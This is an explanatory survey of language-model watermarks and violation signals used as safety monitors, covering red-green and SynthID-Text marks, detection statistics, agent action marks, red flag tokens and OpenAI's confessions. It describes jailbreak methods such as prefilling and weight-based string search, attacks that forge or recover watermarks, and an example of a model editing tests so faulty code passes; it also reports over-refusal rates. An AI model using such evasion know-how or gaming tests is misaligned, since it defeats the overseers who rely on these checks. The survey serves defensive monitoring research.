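# Watermarks as safety monitors: signals that a language model gives when its output breaks a usage policy

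## Background: watermarks, keys and safety monitors

A language model watermark is a hidden statistical signal in the model's output or internal states that someone can detect with a secret number called the key. Developers mostly use watermarks to establish where a text came from. They mark everything the model writes, so finding the mark later is evidence that the model helped produce the text. Since 2025, a few research groups have instead tried training a model to give a detectable signal only when its output breaks a usage policy, such as a ban on help with making weapons, so that the company running the model can identify those responses. The direct evidence that this works comes from a few small studies, mostly on small, openly released models.

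### How a language model picks its words

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and a typical vocabulary holds at least 50,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one. Software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

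How much the draw matters depends on the sentence. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives two examples. After "The weather today was cold and", the word "sugary" is very unlikely, while "overcast" and "grey" are both likely and few readers would mind which one they got. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" will do. Researchers call the first kind of text high-entropy, meaning that the probability is spread over several tokens, and the second kind low-entropy. A watermark in the wording needs high-entropy text, because where the model has no real choice of token, adding a signal would damage the text.

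### The red-green watermark

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known way of using those free choices. Before each draw, the software feeds the key and the token or tokens just written into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The software uses this output to split the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fixed share γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. It then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, applies softmax and draws as usual. Because the split depends on the preceding text, a word that is green after "and" may be red after "very", and no word gets a boost throughout the text.

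Setting δ to 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against the red ones by *e*², or about 7.4. Suppose "overcast" has a 35% chance and is green, while every other candidate is red. Its chance rises to 80%. Now suppose "Mathematica" has a 99% chance and is red, and, in the worst case, every other token is green. Its chance falls only to 93%. The rule therefore affects the text much more where several words would fit than where only one would.

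A program called the detector looks for the mark. It needs the text and the key, but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many tokens are on their lists. Someone without the key can't rebuild the lists and sees ordinary prose.

If the function uses only one preceding token, an attacker can collect a lot of marked text, tabulate which tokens follow which, and recover part of the lists without the key. Using more tokens blocks this attack but makes the mark fragile, because changing a single word scrambles the list at every later position that depended on it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest two or three preceding tokens for the simple version of the scheme.

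### Testing a text for the mark

A writer who knows nothing of the key will hit green tokens by chance, at a rate of about γ. The test asks whether the count is higher than chance can comfortably explain. With *G* green tokens in a text of *T* tokens, the statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

which is the surplus of green tokens divided by the typical size of chance fluctuations. Take γ = 0.25 and a text of 200 tokens. Chance predicts 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the detector finds 80, the surplus is 30 and z = 4.9. On the usual bell-curve approximation, an unmarked text would score that high about once in two million tries.

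If the text is cut to 25 tokens and the share of green stays at 40%, the detector finds 10 green tokens where 6.25 are expected by chance, so z = 1.7. On the same approximation, about one in 24 unmarked texts would score that high, which is far too many to justify an accusation. The watermark is as strong as before, but there is less text to average over. For a given green share, z grows with the square root of the length, so a text at 40% green needs about 134 tokens to pass z = 4. Kirchenbauer and colleagues often use this cut-off, which corresponds to a false alarm rate of about 3 in 100,000.

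Even a short text can be detected if the watermark strongly favours green tokens and the model has many possible wordings to choose from. One 36-token sample in their paper contains 28 green tokens where chance predicts 9, for a reported z of 7.4. But at a fixed length, detection depends heavily on the strength setting, δ. They generated roughly 500 news-style passages of about 200 tokens for each setting, using a model with 1.3 billion parameters and a green share of 0.25. At a cut-off of z = 4, the detector identified 99.4% of marked passages with δ = 2 and 72.9% with δ = 1. It flagged none of the human-written passages in either run. The misses were mostly low-entropy text, as expected. In one case the model reproduced a sports report almost word for word from its training data, and the passage scored z = −1.13, slightly less green than chance.

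The false alarm figures are less reliable than the detection figures, because 500 human texts are too few to reliably estimate an error rate of 3 in 100,000. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) tested 100,000 unwatermarked Wikipedia texts of 256 tokens, each against ten different keys. The detector raised far more false alarms than the formula predicts. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports the same gap on 500 unmarked texts.

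The excess has two causes. First, the bell curve approximates the real distribution of green counts poorly in the far tail and for short texts. In the 25-token example above, the exact binomial calculation gives a 7% chance of a false alarm, while the approximation gives 4%. For 80 green tokens in 200, the exact calculation gives about one in 450,000 instead of one in two million. Second, the same preceding tokens always produce the same green list, so a phrase that recurs twenty times gives the same result twenty times, but the test counts these as twenty independent results. Fernandez and colleagues show an ordinary encyclopedia entry on a genus of insects, full of repeated line breaks, for which the test calculated a probability of about 1 in 10²¹ for such a high green count.

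The fix is to use the exact binomial calculation and to count each repeated combination only once, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already recommended. With both changes, the measured false alarm rates matched the theory almost perfectly, as long as the green list depended on at least one preceding token. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) later proved in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* that a slightly corrected z-test is sound for long, sufficiently varied texts if the detector drops repeats.

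### What a safety monitor does

A safety monitor reads a model's responses, often along with the prompts, and scores how likely each response is to break the provider's policy. It flags any response that scores above a threshold. Many providers use a guard model, a separate classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. The monitor doesn't have to block a flagged response. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev et al., 2026) describes monitoring as a process that runs without the user's knowledge and lets the provider review successful misuse afterwards, respond to it and strengthen the model.

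The provider usually sets the threshold according to how many false alarms it will accept. It scores a set of responses that it knows to be permitted and places the threshold so that only, say, 1% of them score above it. That 1% is the false-positive rate, the share of permitted outputs that the monitor wrongly flags. At that threshold, the detection rate is the share of violating outputs that the monitor flags, and the evasion rate is the share that it misses.

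For example, suppose a provider scores 100 permitted responses and 10 violating ones, and sets the threshold so that exactly one permitted response lies above it, for a false-positive rate of 1%. Four of the violating responses score higher than every permitted one. The other six each score higher than 90 of the permitted responses and lower than the remaining ten. The monitor therefore catches four of the ten violations, for a detection rate of 40% and an evasion rate of 60%.

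Researchers often also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen violating output scores above a randomly chosen permitted one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. In the example there are 1,000 such pairs. The four high-scoring violations score above the permitted output in all 400 of their pairs, and the other six do so in 540 of 600. This gives a high AUROC of 0.94, even though the monitor misses most of the violations.

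Aremu and colleagues tested their monitor on four families of jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a model's safety training. The AUROC ranged from 0.90 to 0.96, but the evasion rate at a 1% false-positive rate ranged from 34% to 68%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no provider would accept, so the evasion rate at a stated false-positive rate is more informative for anyone considering running such a monitor.

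Even a 1% false-positive rate may be too high. If a service produces a million responses a day and one in a thousand breaks the policy, a monitor with that rate that catches 40% of violations would correctly flag 400 responses a day and wrongly flag 9,990. Somebody would have to read about 25 false flags for every genuine one.

### "This model wrote it" and "this breaks the policy"

A provenance watermark goes into everything a model writes, whether a recipe or a phishing email, so detecting one is not evidence that the text breaks a usage policy. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* cautions that a detected mark shows only that Claude processed the text, and Claude may only have translated or proofread someone else's writing. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency*, an article on the student and workplace uses of such marks, says that a mark cannot show whether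 the author "has behaved badly". A provenance mark is even less useful to a provider monitoring its own service, because the provider already knows which model produced each response.

The two claims also rest on different kinds of error rate. For provenance, a false positive is a text that someone wrote without knowledge of the key but that the test flags anyway. Because the key is random and independent of such a text, the provider can calculate the false-positive rate, subject to the repairs described above. The provider has to measure the rate for "this breaks the policy" on a sample of permitted responses, because no formula gives it, and the estimate is only as good as the sample and the labels. A model that has learned to watermark harmful text may also watermark a harmless chemistry lesson by mistake. The z-test will then correctly find the watermark, but the provider will have flagged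 a permitted response.

A violation mark is any signal that a model learns to give only when its output breaks a policy. Researchers have put the signal in three places. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict an unused vocabulary entry, the red flag token, while writing harmful text. The provider can check the token's probability against a threshold and filter the token out before the user sees it. Gloaguen and colleagues put the signal in the wording. Their conditional text watermark is a red-green pattern that the model produces only in a chosen domain, which was French in their main experiments and harmful content in a smaller one. Aremu and colleagues put the signal in the hidden states, the vectors that a model computes at each layer for each token. To create their activation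 watermark, they train the model to align those vectors with a secret direction when a response breaks the policy and to turn them away from it otherwise.

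## Watermarks placed in everything a model writes

Because a provenance watermark goes into every response, it helps enforce a usage policy only after a text has left the service. When a scam letter or a batch of fake reviews turns up elsewhere, the watermark can help investigators work out which company's model produced it, and therefore whose records to search.

### How Claude's text watermark works

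Anthropic marks the text of its Claude models with a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. Unlike the red-green scheme, which raises the probability of some words, SynthID-Text changes only the source of the randomness used to choose each word. Anthropic traces this idea to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and compares it to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves look just as random, but someone who knows pi and has a record of the game can tell where they came from.

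SynthID-Text chooses each token through a tournament. The software first draws a set of candidate tokens from the model's usual probabilities, so a likely token can enter several times. It then uses the key and the last few tokens to give every token in the vocabulary a pseudorandom score of 0 or 1. It compares the candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the higher score, breaking ties at random. It then pairs the winners and compares them using a new set of scores, repeating this until one token remains.

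Suppose "overcast" has a 60% chance and "grey" has 40%, and the tournament has a single round with two candidates. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, "overcast" wins unless both candidates are "grey", so its chance rises to 84%. If the scores are reversed, it wins only when both candidates are "overcast", and its chance falls to 36%. If the scores are equal, its chance stays at 60%. The four combinations of scores are equally likely, so its average chance is 60%, the same as without a watermark. The watermark is still detectable because the winning word has a score of 1 in 62% of cases, against 50% for text written without the key. Further rounds add more evidence per token. As with the red-green scheme, the watermark is weak in low-entropy text.

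Google DeepMind served a watermarked model to some of the traffic to its Gemini chatbot and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Human raters who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. Anthropic reports a similar result from internal tests but gives no figures.

### The EU marking duty

Anthropic introduced the mark to comply with Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026), Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable and detectable way. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Around 190 organisations have signed a Code of Practice that sets out how providers can meet it. The Indian Express' *Will Anthropic's new AI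 text watermarking method make Claude's responses worse?* notes that signing is voluntary, but providers who don't sign must still comply with the duty.

The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes a separate, narrower duty to tell readers that a text is AI-generated. This duty generally applies only to text published to inform the public on certain topics of public interest, and it does not apply if someone legally responsible for the publication has genuinely reviewed the text. Neither duty depends on whether the text is harmful.

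Anthropic's help page now lists 19 Claude models with text marking, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, although six of the older ones may not carry the mark reliably under non-default sampling settings. Nearly all 19 also carry the mark when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to make older models comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*. Anthropic applies the mark worldwide because it has no durable way to restrict the mark to one region.

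Among the other signatories, Google has marked Gemini's text since 2024, according to ETV Bharat's *How AI-Generated Text Can Be Detected Using Invisible Watermarks* (2026). Axios reports that in August 2026 OpenAI still marked mainly images and audio, though ETV Bharat reports that the company had promised to extend this to text. Each company has its own key, and possibly its own method, so Anthropic's detector cannot recognise text from Gemini or ChatGPT.

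Few people can run that detector. It is in private preview, and Anthropic grants access on application. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups are eligible, as are some businesses that must check their own Claude outputs. Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that an ordinary reader who suspects a text came from Claude has no way to test it.

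### A fraudulent message in the wild

Suppose a woman receives a 300-word email that appears to come from her bank and asks her to enter her password on a linked page. She reports the email to the police, who have access to Anthropic's detector, and the detector finds the watermark.

The police and Anthropic now know that Claude probably handled at least part of the text, but not whether it composed the fraud. The sender may have used Claude only to translate the email. Or the sender may have replaced the link in a copy of a genuine notice that the bank's staff had drafted with Claude. In that case, the marked words were harmless when Claude wrote them, and even a perfect violation monitor would have had nothing to flag.

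The police also don't know who sent the message. Anthropic states that neither the watermark nor the key holds any information about the user, the organisation or the chat. To find the account, Anthropic would need to have kept copies of Claude's responses, each linked to an account, until the police asked. It would also need a search that tolerates small changes, since the sender may have altered names and dates. If the sender used Claude through another company's app, Anthropic's records might lead only to that company, which would have to identify the customer from its own logs. The stored conversation would also help establish intent, because it would show whether the user had asked for a fake bank notice or for something innocent.

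A provider with all these records could find the account even if the text had no watermark. The watermark only gives the provider a reason to search, because it suggests that the text is in Anthropic's records rather than another company's.

The police could have concluded even less from a negative result. Heavy rewriting can remove the mark, and a short message may not show it. The Indian Express reports that Claude's text carries a mark above 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Anthropic itself gives no cut-off and says only that confidence grows with length. Many scams are text messages of a few dozen words, well below the newspaper's figure.

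### Giving each account its own key

A provider could design the watermark to identify the account that generated a text. It could encode an account number in the mark, making it a multi-bit watermark. Or it could use a zero-bit watermark, which shows only that the mark is present, and give each account a different key. The provider would then test a text against every key to find the one that fits.

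Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026), in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*, measured how well the second approach works. They tested nine text methods, including SynthID-Text, on a model with 14 billion parameters, and three image methods on an image generator. Up to 16 simulated accounts answered the same prompts under different keys, so differences in subject matter could not identify the accounts. For each key, they set a threshold that 1% of the outputs made under other keys would pass. They attributed each output to the highest-scoring key if its score passed that key's threshold. With 16 accounts, they attributed at least 96% of outputs correctly for every method.

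The chance of a false match grows with the number of accounts, because each account has its own key. If each key has a 1% chance of matching an unrelated text and the chances are independent, at least one of 16 keys will match about 15% of the time. With a million keys, about 10,000 would match. To keep the chance of any false match at 1% across a million accounts, the provider would need a false-positive rate of one in 100 million per key. If 40% of a text's tokens are green under a red-green watermark, where chance predicts 25%, about 260 tokens would be enough by the bell-curve approximation. That is roughly twice the length needed to pass z = 4. However, the approximation is unreliable so far into the tail, and the provider would have to run a million tests on each text.

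Aremu and colleagues also tested what an outsider could learn without a key or detector. They trained a classifier on red-green text from known accounts, then used it to identify which account had produced new text. Among 16 accounts, where guessing would be right 6.25% of the time, the classifier was right 11.3% of the time with 100 training examples per account and 73.0% of the time with 4,000. When the accounts shared one key, or when the text had no watermark, accuracy fell to near chance, so the classifier must have been learning the keys' patterns and not differences in content.

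This could threaten the anonymity of someone who publishes under both a known name and a pseudonym, but the experiment's conditions favoured the outsider. Few people publish thousands of labelled AI outputs, and the green lists depended on only one preceding token, which makes their pattern easier to learn. The researchers did not try the attack on SynthID-Text or on paraphrased text. In a separate test, the classifier identified all 100 texts from one target account but also wrongly assigned 48 of 1,500 other texts to it. If only one text in a thousand came from the target, that error rate would produce about 32 false matches for every true one.

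Per-account keys would help in the bank fraud case, because the provider could trace the email to an account even after deleting its logs, as long as it had kept the list of keys. But anyone with the detector and the list could also follow an account's published writing for as long as the keys stayed the same, including writing that breaks no rule. Aremu and colleagues therefore want limits on how long keys stay tied to accounts and on who may use the detector. The EU Code already requires detection services to have safeguards on purpose, retention and access. As Anthropic describes it, Claude's mark does not distinguish between users, so nobody could use it to follow an account's writing or to find the fraudster.

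### Marks in an agent's choice of actions

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, choosing a tool or action at each step. Its misuse may leave little text behind. If an agent buys goods with a stolen card, the evidence is a log of clicks and purchases. Several groups have therefore put watermarks in the agent's choice of actions. An early design, *Agent Guide* (2025), biases the agent towards certain behaviours, much as the red-green scheme biases a model towards certain words. Its detector applies a z-test over several rounds of decisions, according to *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026).

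A bias that is harmless in prose can send an agent down the wrong path. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentMark*, avoid the bias by asking the agent for a list of possible actions with probabilities, and then hiding an identifier in the draw. Suppose the probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%. The method splits them into groups of equally likely actions:

- 20% of the time, the group contains only the first action.
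- 20% of the time, it contains the first two.
- 60% of the time, it contains all three.

The secret key determines which group is drawn, and the identifier's bits, scrambled with the key, select an action from that group. The first action still comes up in 20% + 10% + 20% = 50% of cases, and the others also keep their original probabilities. A group of one action carries no information, a group of two carries one bit, and a group of three carries about one and a half. A verifier with the key and the log can repeat the draw of the group and read off the bits. Because the identifier is spread over many steps, the verifier can recover it even if part of the log is missing.

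In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the unmarked agent completed 89.5% of the tasks in the main test set. The agent with AgentMark completed 89.3%, and an agent with a red-green bias on its actions completed 78.8% and needed more steps. In ToolBench, where agents choose between software tools, the differences were small: 59.9% without a mark, 59.7% with AgentMark and 58.5% with the bias. The ToolBench agents had less freedom of choice, and each task carried only about 5 bits. An identifier for one of a million users takes 20 bits, and the method needs about 8 more to bring false positives below 1%. The verifier would therefore need logs from about six tasks, and a single short act of misuse could easily involve fewer.

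The verifier also needs an exact log of the agent's observations. When Huang and colleagues reworded the observations without changing their meaning, the verifier recovered the right bits from only about 17% of marked steps.

A watermark in an agent's actions indicates who owns the agent, so someone could forge it to frame the owner. Rahaman, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents*, consider a marketplace that has the log of a disputed purchase and wants to know whose agent made the purchase. They simulated an attacker who studies 200 marked logs, learns which actions the watermark favours in which situations, and edits 50 unmarked logs to match. With a key schedule like AgentMark's, 17 of the 50 forgeries passed a check for the owner's mark, and the verifier attributed eight of those to the owner. When the researchers mixed a fresh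 session number into the key for every run, one forgery passed and the verifier attributed none to the owner. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (2026) describes another design of this kind and cautions that such marks are "provenance signals, not authentication infrastructure".

All these schemes identify who ran the agent. An agent that books a train ticket carries the same mark as one that empties a stranger's bank account if both have the same owner, so someone still has to read the log to tell which one broke the rules.

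### Whether the mark weakens refusals

A watermark that changes how a model picks its words could also change how often it refuses harmful requests. Verma, Phan and Trivedi tested this in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) on four small open models (Phi-3-Mini, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters), with further tests on larger ones. They used 3,819 harmful prompts and 680 harmless ones that sound harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. They compared unmarked responses with responses under the red-green scheme and under Aaronson's Gumbel scheme. The Gumbel scheme uses the key and the preceding tokens to generate a random-looking number for each candidate token, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Averaged over all possible keys, the scheme picks each token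 with its original probability.

The effect varied by model. Qwen2-7B's unsafe responses rose by 1.2% under the red-green scheme and 3.9% under Gumbel, and it refused fewer harmless requests. Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe responses, but mainly because it refused far more requests of all kinds. Its reported over-refusal figures are 14.2% for red-green and 43.5% for Gumbel. Llama and Mistral refused about as many harmless requests as before, but gave more unsafe responses.

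The red-green result is fairly simple to explain, because the key assigns words to the green list without regard to meaning. A word that would begin a refusal may therefore be red while one that would begin a harmful answer is green. The Gumbel result is more surprising, since the scheme preserves the probabilities on average. Verma and colleagues attribute it to the loss of randomness under a fixed key. One plausible mechanism is that every response begins after the same few formatting tokens. If the random-looking numbers depend only on those tokens, each response starts with the same numbers, and a key that happens to favour "Sure" over "Sorry" will do so for every prompt.

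Their remedy is to generate two to four marked responses, score each with a separate model trained to judge response quality, and return the best. Even a few samples raise the expected score considerably. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of two lies on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four 1.03. With four samples, truthfulness matched or exceeded the unmarked baseline on all four models, and unsafe responses fell. Taking the best of two changed the detector's miss rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. The Gumbel scheme needed a modification because it otherwise gives the same response to the same prompt every time, and the modified version no longer preserves the probabilities exactly.

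The comparison somewhat overstates the remedy's benefit, because it sets the best of several marked responses against a single unmarked one. Picking the best of four responses would improve an unmarked model's output too. The provider also pays to generate the responses it discards.

Verma and colleagues did not test SynthID-Text. Their red-green result does not apply to it, because SynthID-Text adds nothing to the logits. Their Gumbel result is more relevant, because the Gumbel method and SynthID-Text both replace the source of randomness. The problem of identical opening tokens could affect any scheme that takes its randomness from a few preceding tokens, unless the provider guards against it. Google DeepMind compared user ratings and answer quality, and Anthropic compared content, creativity and readability. Neither company's reported results include a refusal rate. They could measure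 it by running the same harmful prompts with the watermark on and off, under several keys.

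## A reserved token that flags harmful text as it is written

Provenance marks appear in both harmless and harmful text. The red flag token is the simplest attempt at a signal that appears only in harmful text. Many open models have vocabulary entries that their developers reserved and never used, and a model normally gives these entries almost no probability. Xhonneux and colleagues trained each of three models to predict one such entry whenever the model is writing harmful text or is about to. The provider's software already computes a probability for every token, so reading this one takes almost no extra computation.

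### Why flag a response instead of refusing

Most safety training teaches a model to replace a harmful answer with a refusal, which changes nearly every word of the response. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that such large changes tend to damage the model's other abilities. Their method changes one prediction and is designed to leave the rest of the text unchanged.

Refusal training also depends on how the response begins. Some services let the user write the opening words of the response, which is called prefilling. If those words agree to the request, a model that has learned to refuse in its first sentence may go on to answer it. The red flag token can appear at any point, so the monitor may still catch the response later.

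The researchers also expect a signal inside the model to improve as the model becomes more capable. For example, a user might make a harmful request in a language that the safety training barely covered. A separate filter might not understand the language, but a model that can write a useful answer in it presumably has some grasp of what the answer says. The researchers' expectation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it.

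Xhonneux and colleagues present the token as an addition to refusal training. They don't expect developers to be able to remove every harmful ability from a model, because many skills are useful in one setting and dangerous in another.

### The three training terms

To get harmful text for training, the researchers took prompts from the training portion of HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They suppressed each model's tendency to refuse and collected 32 harmful responses per prompt. They also used the models' original refusals. For benign text, they used 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers.

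At each training step, the software picks a random position *i* in a harmful response and inserts the flag there. Let *x* be the prompt, *y* the response, *p* the probabilities from the model in training and *q* the probabilities from a frozen copy of the original model. The first term penalises the model for failing to predict the flag:

L₁ = −Σ log p(flag | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁), summed over j = k, …, i

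If the model gives the flag a probability of 0.001 at a position, the penalty is 6.9. At a probability of 0.5 it is 0.7, and at 1 it is zero. The sum starts at a minimum position *k*, which the researchers set to 16 for Llama 3.2 and Mistral so that these models would not learn to predict the flag immediately after every prompt. They set it to 0 for Phi-3.5. With *k* = 16 and *i* = 20, for example, the model receives a penalty at each of five positions. The software draws *i* from a distribution that favours early positions.

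The second term keeps the flag from affecting the text after it:

L₂ = KL( p(yᵢ, yᵢ₊₁, … | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, flag) ‖ q(yᵢ, yᵢ₊₁, … | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) )

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. At a single position, it is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over the vocabulary, and it is zero if the two models agree exactly. If the original model gives two words equal chances and the trained model gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.02. If the original model starts its answer with "Sure" 98% of the time and "Sorry" 2% of the time, and training reverses these figures, the divergence is 3.7. Refusal training requires large changes like this second one, but L₂ penalises them.

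In about half of the training steps, the researchers also hid the prompt and the earlier part of the response from the trained model when computing L₂. The model could then rely only on the flag, which encouraged it to store information about the preceding text in the flag's internal representation.

The third term compares the two models on benign examples:

L₃ = KL( p(y | x) ‖ q(y | x) )

This keeps ordinary answers close to the original. It also teaches the model to withhold the flag, because the original model gives the flag almost no probability in benign text. The total loss that training minimises is

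L = 3L₁ + L₂ + 8L₃

None of the terms makes a harmful response more likely, so developers can combine the method with refusal training. The terms also don't reduce the harm in a response, so all of the protection comes from what the provider does when it sees the flag.

### Reading the flag

A provider that only waited for the model to write the token would miss many harmful responses. If the token has a 0.1% chance of appearing at each of 100 positions, it will appear in fewer than one in ten such responses. The provider could make it appear more often by adding a constant to its logit. A constant of 7, for example, would raise its probability at a given position from 0.1% to about 52%.

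Xhonneux and colleagues read the token's probability directly and flagged any response in which it crossed a threshold. They set the threshold at 0.001 for Llama 3.2 and Phi-3.5 and at 0.01 for Mistral. If the model writes the token, the provider removes it before sending the text.

The flag probability is a score whose scale differs between models, so a value of 0.001 doesn't mean that the response has a one in a thousand chance of being harmful. The provider therefore has to choose the threshold by scoring permitted responses, as with any other monitor.

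Those permitted responses should be about as long as the ones the service produces, because a longer response gives the flag more chances to cross the threshold by mistake. If each token of harmless text had an independent one in 10,000 chance of triggering a false alarm, a 50-token response would trigger at least one 0.5% of the time, and a 2,000-token response would do so 18% of the time.

### How well it worked

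The three models are small by current standards, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the researchers trained each on a single GPU. They tested the models on 159 harmful prompts from a separate portion of HarmBench and 159 benign prompts. Of the benign prompts, 119 came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, and 40 were worded similarly to the harmful ones.

The researchers compared their method with three baselines:

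- the original model, which already had some safety training
- the model after adversarial training, which teaches it to refuse even when an attacker disturbs its internal representation of the prompt
- a model that learned to predict the flag only as the first token of its response

They counted a defence as successful if the model refused, as judged by GPT-4o, or if the flag crossed its threshold.

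The method worked almost perfectly against prefilling on all three models. On Llama it did much better than adversarial training, which failed to make the model refuse most harmful requests once the response had begun by agreeing. The provider can also read the flag's probability over the prefilled words, so it may catch the response before the model adds anything.

The results were also nearly perfect against repeated sampling, in which the attacker sends the same request up to 16 times in the hope that one attempt gets an answer. If refusals are the only defense, the model fails to refuse 5% of the time, and the attempts are independent, the attacker has a 56% chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 16 tries. If a monitor also blocks 95% of harmful answers, that chance falls to about 4%. Real failures are less independent, because a prompt that gets past the monitor once may well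 do so again.

A third kind of attack uses another language model to rewrite the request until the target answers it. Xhonneux and colleagues report very good results against this as well. In a fourth kind, an attacker with access to the model's weights searches for a string of text that makes it comply. The model with the flag resisted this attack better than the original model did, but not very well.

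An outside user of a closed model doesn't have the weights, although strings found to evade the flag on one model sometimes work on another. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can ignore the flag, so they don't need to evade it.

The fourth attack also searches only for text that makes the model agree to the request. A harder test would use an adaptive attacker, who knows how the monitor works and searches for text that makes the model comply while keeping the flag's probability low.

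The models with the flag scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Adversarial training lowered the score on the benign prompts by 4%, which suggests it made the model refuse some harmless requests.

The benign set is too small to show that false positives are rare enough for a large service. Even if a monitor flagged none of 159 benign responses, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 1.9% at the 95% confidence level.

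### Separating the flag from the refusals

Because a refusal also counts as a success, the success rate can make the flag look better than it is. Suppose the defence succeeds against 95 of 100 attacks. If the model refused 40 of them, the flag caught 55 of the 60 harmful responses, or 92%. If the model refused 90, the flag caught only five of the ten harmful responses, or 50%, even though the success rate is the same.

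The original model's refusal rate gives a rough way to separate the flag's effect from that of refusals, as long as training with the flag didn't change how often the model refuses. Xhonneux and colleagues made this comparison and found that the flag caught attacks the model had not refused. The prefilling result on Llama is probably the best evidence for the flag itself. If even adversarial training could not produce many refusals against this attack, the flag probably accounts for most of the near-perfect result.

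Even this calculation treats every response that isn't a refusal as a violation, but a model under attack may produce a vague or useless answer that breaks no policy. To measure the detection rate properly, someone would have to label the responses themselves and count flags only among the harmful ones.

Xhonneux and colleagues note that the flag also becomes more likely when the model refuses. This happens because L₁ starts penalising the model before it has written much, so the model learns to predict the flag partly from the prompt. A provider looking for attempted misuse might welcome that, but for a monitor of harmful output, a flagged refusal is a false positive. The success rate does not reflect these errors, because a refused attack counts as a success whether or not the flag appears.

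The version that learned the flag only as the first token did only slightly worse than the full method on most attacks, with a larger gap on the attack that uses the model's weights. At that position the model has seen the request but has written nothing, so much of the signal may come from recognising a harmful request. This is fairly easy on HarmBench, because its prompts ask for harmful things and the training and test prompts come from the same collection. A harder test would use innocent-looking requests that lead to harmful answers.

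There is better evidence that the flag responds to what happens during a conversation. The researchers trained the models only on single exchanges, then tested them on 50 harmless UltraChat conversations with harmful requests added at the end. In one example, the user asks about a picket line and a Californian climate law before asking how to build a bomb. The flag's probability stays low throughout the earlier answers and rises sharply with the harmful one. Across the test, the signal did not weaken as the conversations grew to about 2,000 tokens, though many real conversations are far longer.

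Xhonneux and colleagues say they lacked the computing resources to tune the method well, so better settings might improve the results. They also tried adding the flag back to a model after an attacker had fine-tuned it.

### Whether the flag is a watermark

Like a watermark, the red flag token is a signal that training builds into the model's generation and that the user doesn't see. But it has no secret key. An open model's files list its reserved tokens, and anyone who can run the trained model can find which one becomes more likely in harmful text. On a hosted service, users can't read the signal because the provider sends them only the text. If the service also reported token probabilities, as some do for developers, the provider would have to leave the flag out of them.

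The flag also leaves no trace in the text. If the model behind the fraudulent bank email had used a red flag token, the police would find no sign of it in the email. Only the provider's records could show that the flag had appeared.

The probability of the red flag token can cross its threshold at a single position, even while the model is reproducing a memorised passage word for word. A red-green watermark needs many tokens of high-entropy text, where the model has a free choice of words. The red flag token is therefore better suited to checking responses on the provider's own service, but it cannot identify them elsewhere.

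### Flags and confessions

A developer can also ask the model about its conduct after it has answered. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early test in which the model answers the user and then writes a second output, the confession, which reports whether it broke any instructions or took unintended shortcuts. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025) describes the confession as a structured assessment of how well the model followed explicit and implicit instructions. Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write such confessions, according to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*.

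In training, OpenAI rewards the main answer for several qualities, including correctness, helpfulness and safety, and separately rewards the confession only for honesty. If the model cheats on a test and then reports it, the report does not lower its reward for the answer. Otherwise, training could teach the model to hide its mistakes.

Confessions can cover behaviour that a red flag token would probably miss. Suppose a model is asked to fix a program but instead edits the tests so that the faulty program passes. The code contains nothing that resembles the harmful text in HarmBench, so the model would probably still give the flag a low probability. In an honest confession, the model would report that it had edited the tests.

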